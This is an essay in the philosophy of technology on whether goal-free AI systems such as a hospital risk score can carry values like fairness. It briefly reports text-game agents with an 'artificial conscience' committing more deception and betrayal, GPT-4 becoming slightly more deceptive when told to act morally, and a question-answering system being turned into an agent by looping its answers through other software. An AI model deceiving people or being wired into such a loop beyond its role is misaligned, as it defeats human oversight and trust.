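# Can AI systems without goals embody values?

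## What it means for a system without goals to carry a value

A non-agentic artificial intelligence (AI) system produces scores, rankings or answers for somebody else to act on, without pursuing goals of its own. Many AI systems are of this kind, including ones that label medical scans, rank posts, forecast electricity demand or answer questions. Whether such a system can carry a value, such as fairness, or a disvalue, such as prejudice, is a new version of an old dispute in the philosophy of technology over whether artefacts, the things people make to perform a function, can themselves be good or bad, or whether only people and their acts can. Most philosophers of technology now hold that artefacts do carry values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, though the opposite view still has defenders.

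Wanting nothing may not be the same as carrying no values. Software that multiplies a patient's test results by some weights and prints a number has no more opinions than a hammer does. If it wants nothing, any values it carries would seem to be those of the people around it. To judge whether that follows, we first need to know what it would be for a system to want something.

### Agency in three parts

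In economics and computer science, a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose its actions to get the most, on average, of what it prefers. Real systems fit this description to varying degrees, so a yes-or-no test is not much use. LawZero, a research group that wants to build highly intelligent AI without goals, instead divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*).

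Affordances are the actions open to the system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. (Philosophers of design use the word differently, for the actions that an artefact makes available to its user.) Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the world and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred outcome. A chess engine, for example, treats a win as better than a loss, although without a goal the two are only different ways for a game to end. LawZero describes this preference as breaking a symmetry between outcomes.

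A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, goals and affordances. A very clever system with strong goals and no affordances cannot affect anything, and one with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the scheme, treated all three as necessary for the dangers of AI escaping human control, so that removing any one would prevent most of them. Fornasiere and colleagues now claim only that removing one reduces the risks substantially.

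The distinction between systems with goals and systems without them is finer than the chess example suggests. Suppose a classifier gives each patient a probability *p* of returning to hospital within a month. Under the usual training method, log likelihood, the penalty is −log *p* if the patient returns and −log(1−*p*) if not. If a share *q* of similar patients return, the average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1−*q*) log(1−*p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, the frequency in the data. If the penalty for patients who return is doubled, the minimum moves to *p* = 2*q*/(1+*q*). Where 20% of patients return, the output that minimizes the average penalty is then about 33%.

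Fornasiere and colleagues count the first classifier as having no goal, because its training objective is "a natural consequence of making observations", and a classifier with double weight on one class as having a preference. That preference is weak, since the second classifier does nothing to bring patients back or keep them away. But somebody decided that missing a patient was worse than a false alarm, and that value judgement changed the output of a system that still doesn't pursue any outcome.

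### From thermostat to agent

People disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Some definitions in AI count it as a simple one, since it senses the temperature and turns on the heat. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that can model the world, compare the outcomes of different actions and pick the action that best serves their goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also places the thermostat below the minimum for an agent, because it compares the room with its setpoint but never weighs whether anything matters. On LawZero's scale, a thermostat would have a single switch as its affordances, almost no intelligence, and slight goal-directedness, because its setpoint favours one temperature over others.

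A medical classifier is far more sophisticated than a thermostat, but it can be less goal-directed. With ordinary training, it has no setpoint and only reads a scan or a record and displays a number, much as a scale displays a weight.

The feed recommender, which decides what a person sees first on a social network, is harder to place. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) treats recommenders as a boundary case and doesn't count many of them as agents, because they match statistical patterns without real goals. Much depends on the training, though, and two recommenders trained differently could look identical to users. One that learns to predict the next click is much like a classifier, but one rewarded for keeping people on the site has something like a preference about what its users do, at least by LawZero's definition.

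A complicated design does not show whether a system has goals. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommenders built on language models, describes systems that divide the work among specialised components with tools and memory but still follow a fixed sequence of steps. It calls these systems agentic in structure but not autonomous in control. A system has more agency when it can determine for itself whether to look up further evidence, ask the user a question, revise the ranking or stop.

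A question-answering model may be much like the classifier or very different from it, because the same language model can be used only to answer questions or as an agent. A model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal as a predictor. Developers can then add one through instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. Software around the model can have the same effect without further training. The model learned from text written by agents, so if the software gives it a text in which somebody pursues a goal, its most likely continuation also serves that goal. If this system also has email, a browser and permission to run code, it is an AI agent and ranks high on all three measures.

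Even a system designed to be non-agentic can end up being used as an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a user who keeps asking such a system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, has other software carry out the answers, and feeds the results back in. Saying that a system only answers questions therefore describes what it can do and leaves open whether it has goals. Even that description holds only while nobody connects the system's answers to something that acts on them.

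### A score for extra care

Suppose a hospital runs a programme that pays for dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complicated illnesses. The programme has too few places for everyone who could benefit, so a computer system gives every patient a score, and staff use the scores to decide who gets the extra care.

Arrangements like this are common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the American hospitals surveyed used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. More than four in five of those users had it identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. The best-known study of such a system is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). At the hospital it examined, the system automatically marked patients for enrolment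 if they scored above the 97th percentile. Patients with lower scores above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who received some background data and considered whether the programme would help.

The hospital wants to know who would benefit most, which is a difficult question about cause and effect. Health systems avoid it by assuming, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the task becomes predicting need. Need is also hard to measure, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that designers often have the system predict future medical spending instead. The resulting score is two steps removed from what the hospital wanted to know.

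The second step caused the harm. Unequal access to care means less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so an accurate predictor of spending will reproduce the gap. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

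The software didn't need a goal for any of this to happen. It can predict costs without preferring that patients be ill or well, or that they be enrolled or turned away. It can also do little on its own, though how much depends on the hospital's rules. A score above the 97th percentile automatically puts a patient on the list, while a score in the band below only prompts a doctor to consider the case.

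A second system could have no such list and only return a probability for whatever question a user asks. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a system of this kind, and their sample questions include whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease and whether an action will cause harm to humans. The user picks the question here, whereas the hospital's developers picked theirs once, for every patient. But someone still has to decide what counts as "effectively" or "harm" before a probability means anything, and that may not be the user.

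### Having, embodying and affecting

People who say that a system like the hospital's "has racist values" or "is just maths" tend to treat different claims as one, even though some could be true and others false.

One claim is that the system has values in the way a person does, meaning that it endorses something. Someone who values honesty thinks lying is wrong and feels some resistance when a lie would benefit them. Goal-directedness is the closest thing to endorsement that engineers can look for, but it falls well short, since nobody thinks a thermostat endorses 20 degrees. If a system lacks even goals in LawZero's sense, there is little basis for claiming that it endorses anything, and for the hospital's score the claim is false.

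A much weaker claim is that the system has effects which people value or deplore. Instrumentalists and their critics can agree that this is true of the score. But it is also true of gravity, which keeps the planets in orbit and makes apples fall on people, so having such effects is not enough to show that a thing carries a value.

The claim that the system embodies a value lies between these. It means that the value belongs to the artefact itself and is not only a fact about its makers, its users or one unlucky outcome. A wheelchair ramp endorses nothing, but many people would say that accessibility belongs to it from the day it is finished, even if its builders cared only about their fee. Others would say that the ramp is just sloped concrete and that accessibility is something people want from it. The ramp's lack of desires doesn't settle which view is right, and the same is true of the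 score. Inferring that a system is neutral because it has no goals requires a further premise, that only a thing capable of endorsing values can carry them, and the two sides disagree about that premise.

Some writers who deny that technology is neutral call artefacts moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this confuses three things: being value-laden, shaping what people do, and meeting the criteria for moral agency. An artefact that invites some actions and hinders others might be value-laden to a degree without being any kind of agent.

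Views on the middle claim fall into three families. Instrumentalists hold that technology is a means whose moral worth comes entirely from the people who make and use it. This view is associated with the value-neutrality thesis, that artefacts contain no values. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends that thesis on the ground that artefacts are dead matter. On design accounts, makers can put values into an artefact through what they intend, the function they give it and the uses they make easy or hard. Mediation accounts, which grew out of the work of Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, focus on how a technology shapes the way people perceive, interpret and act on the world.

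All three can agree on what happened to the patients, but their disagreement matters in practice once the hospital asks who should answer for it. An instrumentalist inquiry would examine the people involved: whoever chose spending as the target, whoever bought the system and set the cut-offs, and the doctors who relied on the score alone for a patient in the middle band. It may find that nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia gives as freedom to act, knowledge and a causal part in the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of the hospitals that used predictive AI made several bodies accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four.

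On a design account, the system itself is also open to moral criticism, and one can examine it before it scores any patients. Hospitals already do some of this, with 82% testing for accuracy and 74% for bias. An instrumentalist can order the same tests, as one would check a thermometer, but will treat a bad result as evidence that somebody made a mistake. A mediation theorist will find the tests insufficient, because running the model on old records cannot show whether a doctor who has just seen a low score listens less carefully to the patient. Somebody has to observe the doctors to learn that.

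## The instrumentalist view: values belong to people, not to tools

Few philosophers have defended the value-neutrality thesis at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, whose chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" appeared in 2014 in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Pitt took the title from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker and thinks the slogan is half right. He says that a gun does nothing by itself and that people seldom kill with their bare hands, but he still holds that the people do the killing.

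The view is common outside philosophy, and people apply it to software as readily as to guns. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example was GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

### A value as an endorsement

Pitt complains that philosophers talk a great deal about values but rarely say what a value is. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. A value in this sense differs from a goal, which is finished once someone reaches it. An honest person still values honesty after telling the truth, and even after an occasional lie.

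People also rank their values, and the ranking changes with the situation. Pitt imagines a man who has already proposed to someone when his dying grandmother asks him to promise to marry the girl two houses away. He promises, because letting her die happy matters more to him than honesty. If she were healthy, he would tell her the truth. Pitt is a pragmatist, so he looks for people's values in what they do and holds that anyone who claims a value must act on it.

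By this definition a hammer has no values, since it endorses nothing and has no motives. Pitt sees that this comes close to settling the question by stipulation, and he describes a dilemma. If only people can have values, then artefacts lack them by definition, and saying so is uninformative. If people pass their values on to whatever they make, then every artefact has values, and saying so of any one is trivial. Pitt needs an argument that doesn't rest on the definition alone, so he asks his opponents to show him the value in an artefact.

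### The low bridges of Long Island

He has in mind a case from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), which describes about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, ordered them built low to keep out buses, which stood twelve feet tall. Poor and Black New Yorkers mostly used public transport, so the bridges limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated park, while White families with cars could drive there. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

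Winner objects to neutrality because people who talk only about good and bad uses will miss cases like the bridges. Everyone used the bridges in the ordinary way, to carry cars, but their design had already determined who could get to the beach.

Pitt replies by imagining a drawing of one of the overpasses. The drawing gives the distance from the road to the underside of the bridge as a number. It also gives many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, which nobody thinks expresses a prejudice. Pitt asks what principle would mark one number as a value and the other as engineering. Examining the finished bridge doesn't help either, because it consists of stone and pavement, and a value has no colour or weight to look for. Pitt accepts that Moses's prejudice, if he had it, may explain why the bridges are low, but denies that this puts the prejudice in the bridges. He adds that if a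 manufacturer had seen a chance to sell lower and cheaper buses, nobody would find Moses's values in the buses.

The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and compares its spread to the children's game in which a whispered sentence changes with each retelling. One German article described Moses as an architect and the parkways as the only roads to the beaches. Winner's preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* puts the bridges on the Long Island Expressway instead of the parkways. Joerges traces the claim about Moses's motive to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event.

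This matters less to the philosophy than one might expect, because the thesis is that artefacts cannot embody values and, as Heyndels points out, a merely possible bridge would refute that as well as a real one. But the dispute does give Pitt some support, because historians turned to interviews and biographies to find out whether prejudice shaped the bridges, and measuring the bridges again would not have helped. Suppose another county had built identical overpasses just to save money. They would stop the same buses, and an instrumentalist would say that the only moral difference between the two sets lies in the people who ordered them.

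Winner can reply that the second set keeps people from the beach too, and that motive was never essential. In the 1970s, disabled Americans drew attention to buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out of public life, mostly through neglect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the harvester was part of a plot. But an instrumentalist can accept all these figures, because they describe effects.

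### Whose value would it be?

Even if someone found a value in an object, they would still have to say whose value it was. Pitt uses the example of the football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university. The president and the alumni may see prestige in it, other people see all that is good about the university, and the players see a route to professional football and a lot of money. Each group finds its own values in the stadium, so Pitt concludes that the values are in the groups, not in the stadium.

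This is harder with manufactured products, because so many people make decisions about them. When a company answers a call for proposals, managers decide whether to bid, designers argue over the options, and others decide on production and marketing. Pitt thinks every choice of one thing over another involves values. By the time the product is on sale, so many values are involved that singling one out would be arbitrary.

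Pitt distinguishes several versions of his thesis. The strong version is that artefacts contain no values. He mostly argues for a weaker one, that even if artefacts could contain values, there would be too many for the claim to be significant. The weaker version is easier to believe but also easier to test, since a critic only has to find an artefact in which one value plainly stands out.

### Neutral tools that still matter morally

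An instrumentalist can accept that tools make a moral difference. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) distinguish a strong neutrality thesis from a weak one. Under both theses, artefacts are never moral agents and are never responsible for their effects. The strong thesis also includes the claim that artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action, which they think is false.

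Peterson and Spahn give the example of a terrorist who presses a red button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase holds a small atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The intention is the same in both cases, but anyone who gives consequences some moral weight will judge the two acts differently because of the bomb. Peterson and Spahn therefore keep only the weak thesis, on which artefacts are passive and have at most instrumental value, while we judge acts as right or wrong.

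They also ask us to imagine that engineers have invented a source of plentiful clean energy that we know nobody will ever use. They find it implausible that this invention has made anything better, though some philosophers hold that giving people a good option is an improvement in itself. Peterson and Spahn add that storms and new volcanic islands also change what a sailor can do, so changing people's options cannot be what makes artefacts morally special.

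The weak thesis is hard to refute because it is compatible with so much. Its defenders can even accept part of the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's reply to the gun slogan, that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman, by counting this as one more effect of the gun. Harms in which nobody seems to act badly are harder for them to explain. An essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET describes an argument by the philosopher David Morrow based on such harms. Morrow reasons that if technology is neutral, an invention can do harm only when its users have vicious preferences or when decent users act in ignorance. Industrial fishing gear seems to be a counterexample, because it makes overfishing cheap, and fishermen who only want to earn a living can together deplete fish stocks.

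According to the essay, these fishermen are probably not all innocent, since a fisherman who knows how overfishing works and keeps fishing anyway deserves some blame. This is a natural reply for an instrumentalist, and it makes responsibility depend heavily on what the users know.

### Looking for values in things

Pitt's argument is easier to assess in the form that Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), gives it:

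1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot do so.
3. Therefore artefacts either embody no values or embody them only trivially.

Miller rejects both premises. Miller argues that requiring values to be identifiable confuses whether a value is there with whether anyone can detect it. For example, cities put high bars across benches so that homeless people cannot lie down, and such designs work well partly because most passers-by never notice them. Miller also defines a value differently, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. This definition does not require motivation, and Miller thinks it shouldn't, because someone can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

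Heyndels also rejects neutrality, but thinks Miller's examples don't refute Pitt's argument. Pitt requires only that values be identifiable by someone with suitable knowledge, so he can accept that most people don't notice them. Few people could tell from a social network's source code whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a programmer could. Similarly, a bench is not a counterexample if an urban historian can work out its purpose.

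Miller proposes a test for identifying values in artefacts, called the Values-Principle. Under this test, an artefact with a value-laden function embodies the value if some of its physical features are needed to perform that function effectively and have no other reasonable justification. Miller's gravest example is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz has studied. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep different people's ashes apart, a design no crematorium for grieving families would want.

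The last condition may exclude the bench, because its bars also help old people to stand up. The furnaces have no such alternative justification, and they are a serious problem for Pitt's claim that an artefact's many values cannot be told apart. An instrumentalist can still answer that the extra chambers are evidence of what the builders wanted, just as a wound can be evidence of a killer's intention without containing that intention. A justification is a reason somebody has for a decision, so if we find that a feature has only one possible justification, we learn something about the people who chose it.

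This is a good answer, but it doesn't justify demanding a value's colour and weight, because the same demand would also rule out functions. As Heyndels observes, Pitt describes artefacts in the vocabulary of physics, which has no word for a malfunction either, yet hammers and cars malfunction. If an artefact can have a function that nobody could find by weighing it, then failing to find a value that way shows little. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who hold that design can put values into artefacts, start from functions for this reason. Instrumentalists would do better to admit that artefacts have functions and deny that having a function means embodying a value.

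Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artifacts last. If Moses built his prejudice into the overpasses, they kept blocking buses long after public opinion had moved against segregation. The New York subway could feasibly have been built for wheelchair users at the start, but converting it now is practically impossible. Old software also persists. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. Replacing such systems is risky because the people who knew what each part was for have left.

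An instrumentalist would say that only the effect lasts in these cases. The overpasses are still nine feet high, but whatever Moses felt about bus passengers ended when he died, and the people who could now raise the bridges but don't are responsible. This argument works less well for software that nobody fully understands, because it is hard to hold people responsible for a choice they don't know they are making.

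Each side also accuses the other of helping people avoid blame. Pitt suspects that people who deny that tools are neutral want to blame machines for their own actions. Miller points to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as a technician with no concern for politics. Neither accusation does much to settle the debate, since Heyndels thinks artefacts can carry values and still holds people responsible for them.

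### Systems that choose and systems that score

Some AI systems arguably make choices, unlike bridges and furnaces. According to the IEET essay, the one obvious way technology could stop being neutral is by having preferences of its own and acting on them. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) use Pitt's own account of values to argue that artificial agents already do this. An agent's goal is a state of affairs it prefers, and it makes decisions that bring that state closer. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that state is winning. They conclude that an agent has a moral value embedded in it if the state it pursues is morally preferable.

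On some accounts, good behaviour isn't enough for a system to embody a value. A cash machine that displays the right balance acts in line with honesty, but it has no representation of honesty and only follows an instruction to show the balance. By contrast, an agent with what researchers call an artificial conscience uses a language model trained on people's moral judgements to score the immorality of each available action. The higher the score, the less likely the agent is to choose that action.

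Swoboda and Lauwaert cite tests on 134 text-based adventure games. An agent with an artificial conscience committed less of ten kinds of wrongdoing than a similar agent without one, but more deception, betrayal and trespassing. When GPT-4 was told to play as a good and moral person, it improved on everything except deception, where it was slightly worse.

An instrumentalist might object that AlphaGo's developers chose its goal and that pursuing a goal is not the same as endorsing it. This objection isn't needed for a system that has no goals. Swoboda and Lauwaert limit their argument to agents, partly because a person usually stands between a non-agentic system and any harm and can make up for the system's lack of moral competence. The hospital's score ranks patients without preferring any of them, just as thermometer readings rank days from cold to hot. If a system must choose between options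 to have values, then Pitt's view still applies to systems without goals, as it does to bridges.

In the same paper, Swoboda and Lauwaert also give a looser test. Critics of neutrality have to show that a technology's design gives good reason to expect effects in line with some value. This test does not mention goals, decisions or representations. The cash machine passes it. A score trained on medical spending also passes, though for a disvalue rather than a value, because anyone who knew about the racial gap in spending could have predicted the result.

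The two tests therefore give different results for the hospital. Instrumentalists can object to the looser test that gravity has predictable effects too. Anyone who says the score embodies unfairness has to explain what feature distinguishes it from gravity.

One candidate for the value Pitt demands to be shown is a representation inside a trained model, which may look more promising than anything in a bridge. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity in a large model that reliably tracked whether a decision was fair. Pitt could answer, as he did about the blueprint, that they had pointed to some numbers that stand for fairness. A model can represent a value without endorsing it, just as fraud investigators can understand deceit as well as fraudsters do without approving of it.

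The artificial conscience illustrates this, because on its own it is a classifier without goals. Given a sentence about smuggling a book out of a shop, it returns a number, and the agent that uses it counts a high number against the action. If a programmer reversed the number's sign, the same representation would steer the agent towards theft. So finding moral concepts inside a goal-free model would not refute Pitt.

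Pitt's critics may not need such a finding. A wheelchair ramp represents nothing, so if accessibility still belongs to it, a thing can have a value without representing it. Heyndels objects to Pitt's definition itself, arguing that a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not the act of endorsing it. If that is right, something that endorses nothing could still embody or violate fairness, and its lack of goals would no longer support Pitt's view.

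### The verdict on the hospital's score

Pitt gives the example of a driver who brakes for a child, but the brakes fail and the car hits the child. He says the fault lies either with the driver, for neglecting the maintenance, or with whoever made, fitted or inspected the brakes badly, and not with the machine. An instrumentalist would treat the score in the hospital case the same way. It gave places to White patients ahead of Black patients who were just as ill, so it worked badly, and someone should repair or replace it.

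As with the stadium, it is hard to say whose value the algorithm embodies. The managers may have wanted to control costs, the nurses to help the sickest patients, and the developers to predict accurately. None of them need have wanted to treat Black patients worse. The Values-Principle does not apply either, because spending is easier to measure than need, which is an innocent justification for using it as the target. Miller accepts this gap in the principle. It also does not cover an HP camera that followed a White woman's face but not a Black man's, though Miller thinks such failures can reveal the makers' unspoken judgements about their users. An instrumentalist can agree, because those judgements belong to the makers.

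Peterson and Spahn's weak thesis explains why the score still matters. A hospital may sincerely mean to help the sickest patient when it gives its last place to whoever has the highest score. Its act is still worse with this score than with a sound one, just as pressing the button is worse when there is a bomb in the suitcase. The score changes how we should judge the hospital's act, but we can't call the score itself unjust. If the hospital had bought the software and never switched it on, there would be nothing in the software to condemn.

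How much blame people deserve then depends on what they knew. Staff who relied on the score before anyone had checked it did not know about the problem. The developers have less of an excuse, because they could have asked whether spending reflects illness equally well in every group. If the hospital keeps using the score unchanged after seeing the comparison, it is responsible for the patients who miss out.

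## Values put there by design: intentions, functions and affordances

Engineers often try to build a value into what they make. Value sensitive design, a method dating from the 1990s, brings moral values into the design process from the start. If Pitt is right that only people have values, the method rests on a mistake, and designers who follow it can at most hope that their products have good effects. In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) ask whether designers can do more. They conclude that an artefact embodies a value if it has the potential to further that value, and has this potential because its makers designed it for that purpose.

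They don't claim that every artefact embodies a value, since one good example would be enough to refute the neutrality thesis.

### Valuable for its own sake

Kroes and van de Poel begin by asking what kind of value an artefact could have. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable only as a means. Separately, its value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own make-up, and extrinsic if it depends on how the thing relates to something else. A mother's wedding ring, for example, has extrinsic final value. Her child treasures it for its own sake, but only because it was hers, so an identical ring from a shop could not replace it.

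Kroes and van de Poel doubt that the instrumental value of tools is really a value. They assume that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for example by admiring, protecting or using it. A sharp knife gives someone a reason to use it only if they already have a reason to cut something, and that reason doesn't come from the knife. The source matters because a reason to protect an object may show nothing about the object itself. Someone who has promised to give an object away tomorrow has a reason to guard it tonight, but that reason comes from the promise.

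Intrinsic value is no more promising. An artefact is a physical object with a function, and it has that function only in relation to what people intend. Without those intentions, it is only a physical object, which nobody supposes has moral value by itself. So Kroes and van de Poel can agree with Pitt that the stone and pavement of a bridge contain no value, but they think he was looking for the wrong kind of value.

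That leaves extrinsic final value. The wedding ring has it, and perhaps so does the guillotine that killed Louis XVI, but nobody designed it into them. Kroes and van de Poel therefore count as embodied only the value that results from an artefact's designed properties. Whether that value is realised also depends on the surroundings. A speed bump embodies traffic safety because of its design, but it makes nobody safer on a racing circuit where drivers show their skill by taking it fast.

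### Dikes, knives and pacemakers

Their main example is the sea dike. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding. This is hard to tell apart from keeping the people there safe, and engineers and lawmakers set the requirements for dikes in terms of safety. The dike protects people because its builders designed it to, so it embodies safety.

A bread knife can help keep someone healthy or help kill them. Its makers designed it for cutting, not for health or murder, so it embodies neither value. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody the value its designers intended either. They meant it to save lives, but it is more likely to kill the patient, so we have no reason to admire the device even if we admire their intentions.

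An artefact can also embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to make chemicals, but it also embodies safety if its designers tried to make accidents unlikely and succeeded. The Long Island overpasses would be another example if Winner was right about Moses. Their function was to carry one road over another, and keeping out Black passengers would have been an intended side effect. Kroes and van de Poel think that overpasses with such a history would embody racism.

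Kroes and van de Poel's closest example to a predictor is the hygrometer, which measures humidity. Museums use hygrometers to protect paintings, but that isn't a hygrometer's function, and using one in a greenhouse isn't misuse, so it embodies no final value. They add that if someone made a special "museum hygrometer", its function might be to protect paintings. Software that predicts medical spending for anyone who wants to know would be like the ordinary hygrometer, while the same software sold to hospitals for finding patients who need extra care is more like the museum model.

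In 2014 Kroes and van de Poel offered their two conditions as sufficient and left open whether they were also necessary. If the conditions are only sufficient, we can use them to show that the dike embodies safety, but we can't clear the knife of blame by showing that it fails them, because it might embody disvalue in some other way. Van de Poel later treated both conditions as necessary.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

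Van de Poel extended the account to AI, where official guidelines now ask for fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Designers' good intentions don't show that a system meets such a guideline, because a bad system can result from them. The values a system realises in use can also mislead. A single fatal crash doesn't prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, since freak conditions or misuse may have caused it. He thinks the guidelines should concern embodied value, which designers intend and which proper use of the system then brings about.

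When a system goes wrong, the remedy depends on which of these values fail to match. If a hospital's score is sound but the staff misread it, the hospital should change how they use it. If the developers meant to find the sickest patients but built something that finds the most expensive ones, they have to change the design. If they never considered treating Black and White patients alike, they have to make fair treatment one of their aims and then redesign the system. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the problem lay in the system's design, and very possibly in its developers' aims too, so retraining the nurses would not have solved it.

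Van de Poel treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system made up of an artefact, the people around it, the rules they follow and the computer code that regulates the system's automated parts. The system embodies a value if it furthers that value because of some parts that people designed for that value. The other parts need not embody the value, and the staff need not hold it personally. A hospital could therefore make its programme fairer by rewriting the rule that assigns places based on scores, without changing the predictor. Van de Poel thinks rules are often the best place to start because they connect the other parts of the system.

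A system that adapts can lose a value it once embodied. Van de Poel describes this in artificial agents, by which he means systems that act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adjust to them. A predictor without goals can lose a value too, because it adapts whenever someone retrains it. Suppose the hospital replaces spending with a count of chronic illnesses, and the scores become fair. A few years later, some clinics in poor districts record fewer diagnoses because they are short of staff. After the next retraining, patients from those clinics get lower scores than equally ill patients elsewhere. Nobody has decided to treat them worse, and the developers' intentions haven't changed, but the score no longer embodies fairness. Because of this risk, van de Poel wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems, and suggests putting some of the rules in code that learning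 cannot change.

### A recommender that spreads untruth

Van de Poel raises the hardest case for his own account. A company designs a recommender to serve its customers, but the system keeps steering them towards falsehoods and towards people who already agree with them. On his account, the system doesn't embody untruth, because nobody designed it for untruth. He admits that this conclusion might seem mistaken, but answers that when a harm occurs systematically, at some point it is no longer enough that the makers didn't intend it. They then have a duty to redesign the system for the opposite value. Until they do, he would say that the system fails to embody a good value, not that it embodies a bad one.

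It seems right that the company has this duty, since it can change the ranking and its customers can't. The description of the recommender is less convincing, because a feed that shows posts in order of date also fails to embody truthfulness, since nobody designed it to favour true posts. A recommender that pushes false posts to the top differs from that feed in a way that matters morally, yet van de Poel's phrase applies equally to both. He could say that they realise different values, but he turned from realised to embodied value because bad results may come from misuse or bad luck. Here they come from ordinary use of the system as the company built it.

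The duty also comes too late if it begins only when the harm has become systematic, because an inspector who examines the recommender before its launch has nothing to object to. Kroes and van de Poel could reply that designers should anticipate how people will use their products, so the duty begins with what they ought to foresee. This is a better answer, but it makes the duty depend on the system's foreseeable effects rather than on the designers' intentions.

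The account also treats good and bad side effects differently. Suppose the recommender turns out to help lonely people find friends, and the company starts to develop and advertise it for that. People now intend the benefit, so the system embodies it. Suppose the company also learns that false posts keep people on the site, and it leaves the ranking alone. It can still say that it only wants people to stay. Many people adopt friendship as an aim and hardly anyone adopts untruth, so if embodied values require intentions, we will find many more good values in technology than bad ones. (Whether real feeds spread untruth is a question for experiments, and the argument doesn't depend on the answer.)

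### Trouble with intentions

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks intentions are the wrong foundation, and Tollon (2021) agrees in *Artifacts and affordances*. Klenk's first objection is that other people can rarely find out what the designers intended. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and design documents help only if they survive. The artefact is a poor guide. A designer may choose wood for a handle because it is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or free of some hazard in other materials, and the handle looks the same in each case.

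This objection proves less than it seems to. As Miller said of hostile benches, a value may be there even if nobody can detect it. Heyndels points out that historians regularly investigate people's intentions, and we would have to reject much of their discipline if we thought this was impossible. Software developers also tend to leave more evidence than bridge builders. The code of the hospital's score shows that the target is spending, but not whether the developers chose spending to save money or because the figures were easy to get.

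The second objection is that embodied values could never change. If a value depends on what the designers intended, it is fixed from the start, since nobody can alter those intentions afterwards. The artefact can only lose the value, by ceasing to further it. But people often repurpose technologies, as when they used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons.

Van de Poel can accept this example. On his view, an artefact is a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how to use it for some purpose. Users who work out a new plan and pass it on to others have redesigned the artefact, even if they leave its physical structure unchanged. Heyndels similarly counts the functions that later users intend as well as the original one. Alfred Nobel probably didn't mean dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that, and their purpose helps explain why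 dynamite is still around. If most uses of an artefact come to differ morally from the original purpose, Heyndels thinks it embodies a different value from before. An instrumentalist will point out that the value an artefact embodies then depends on what most users do.

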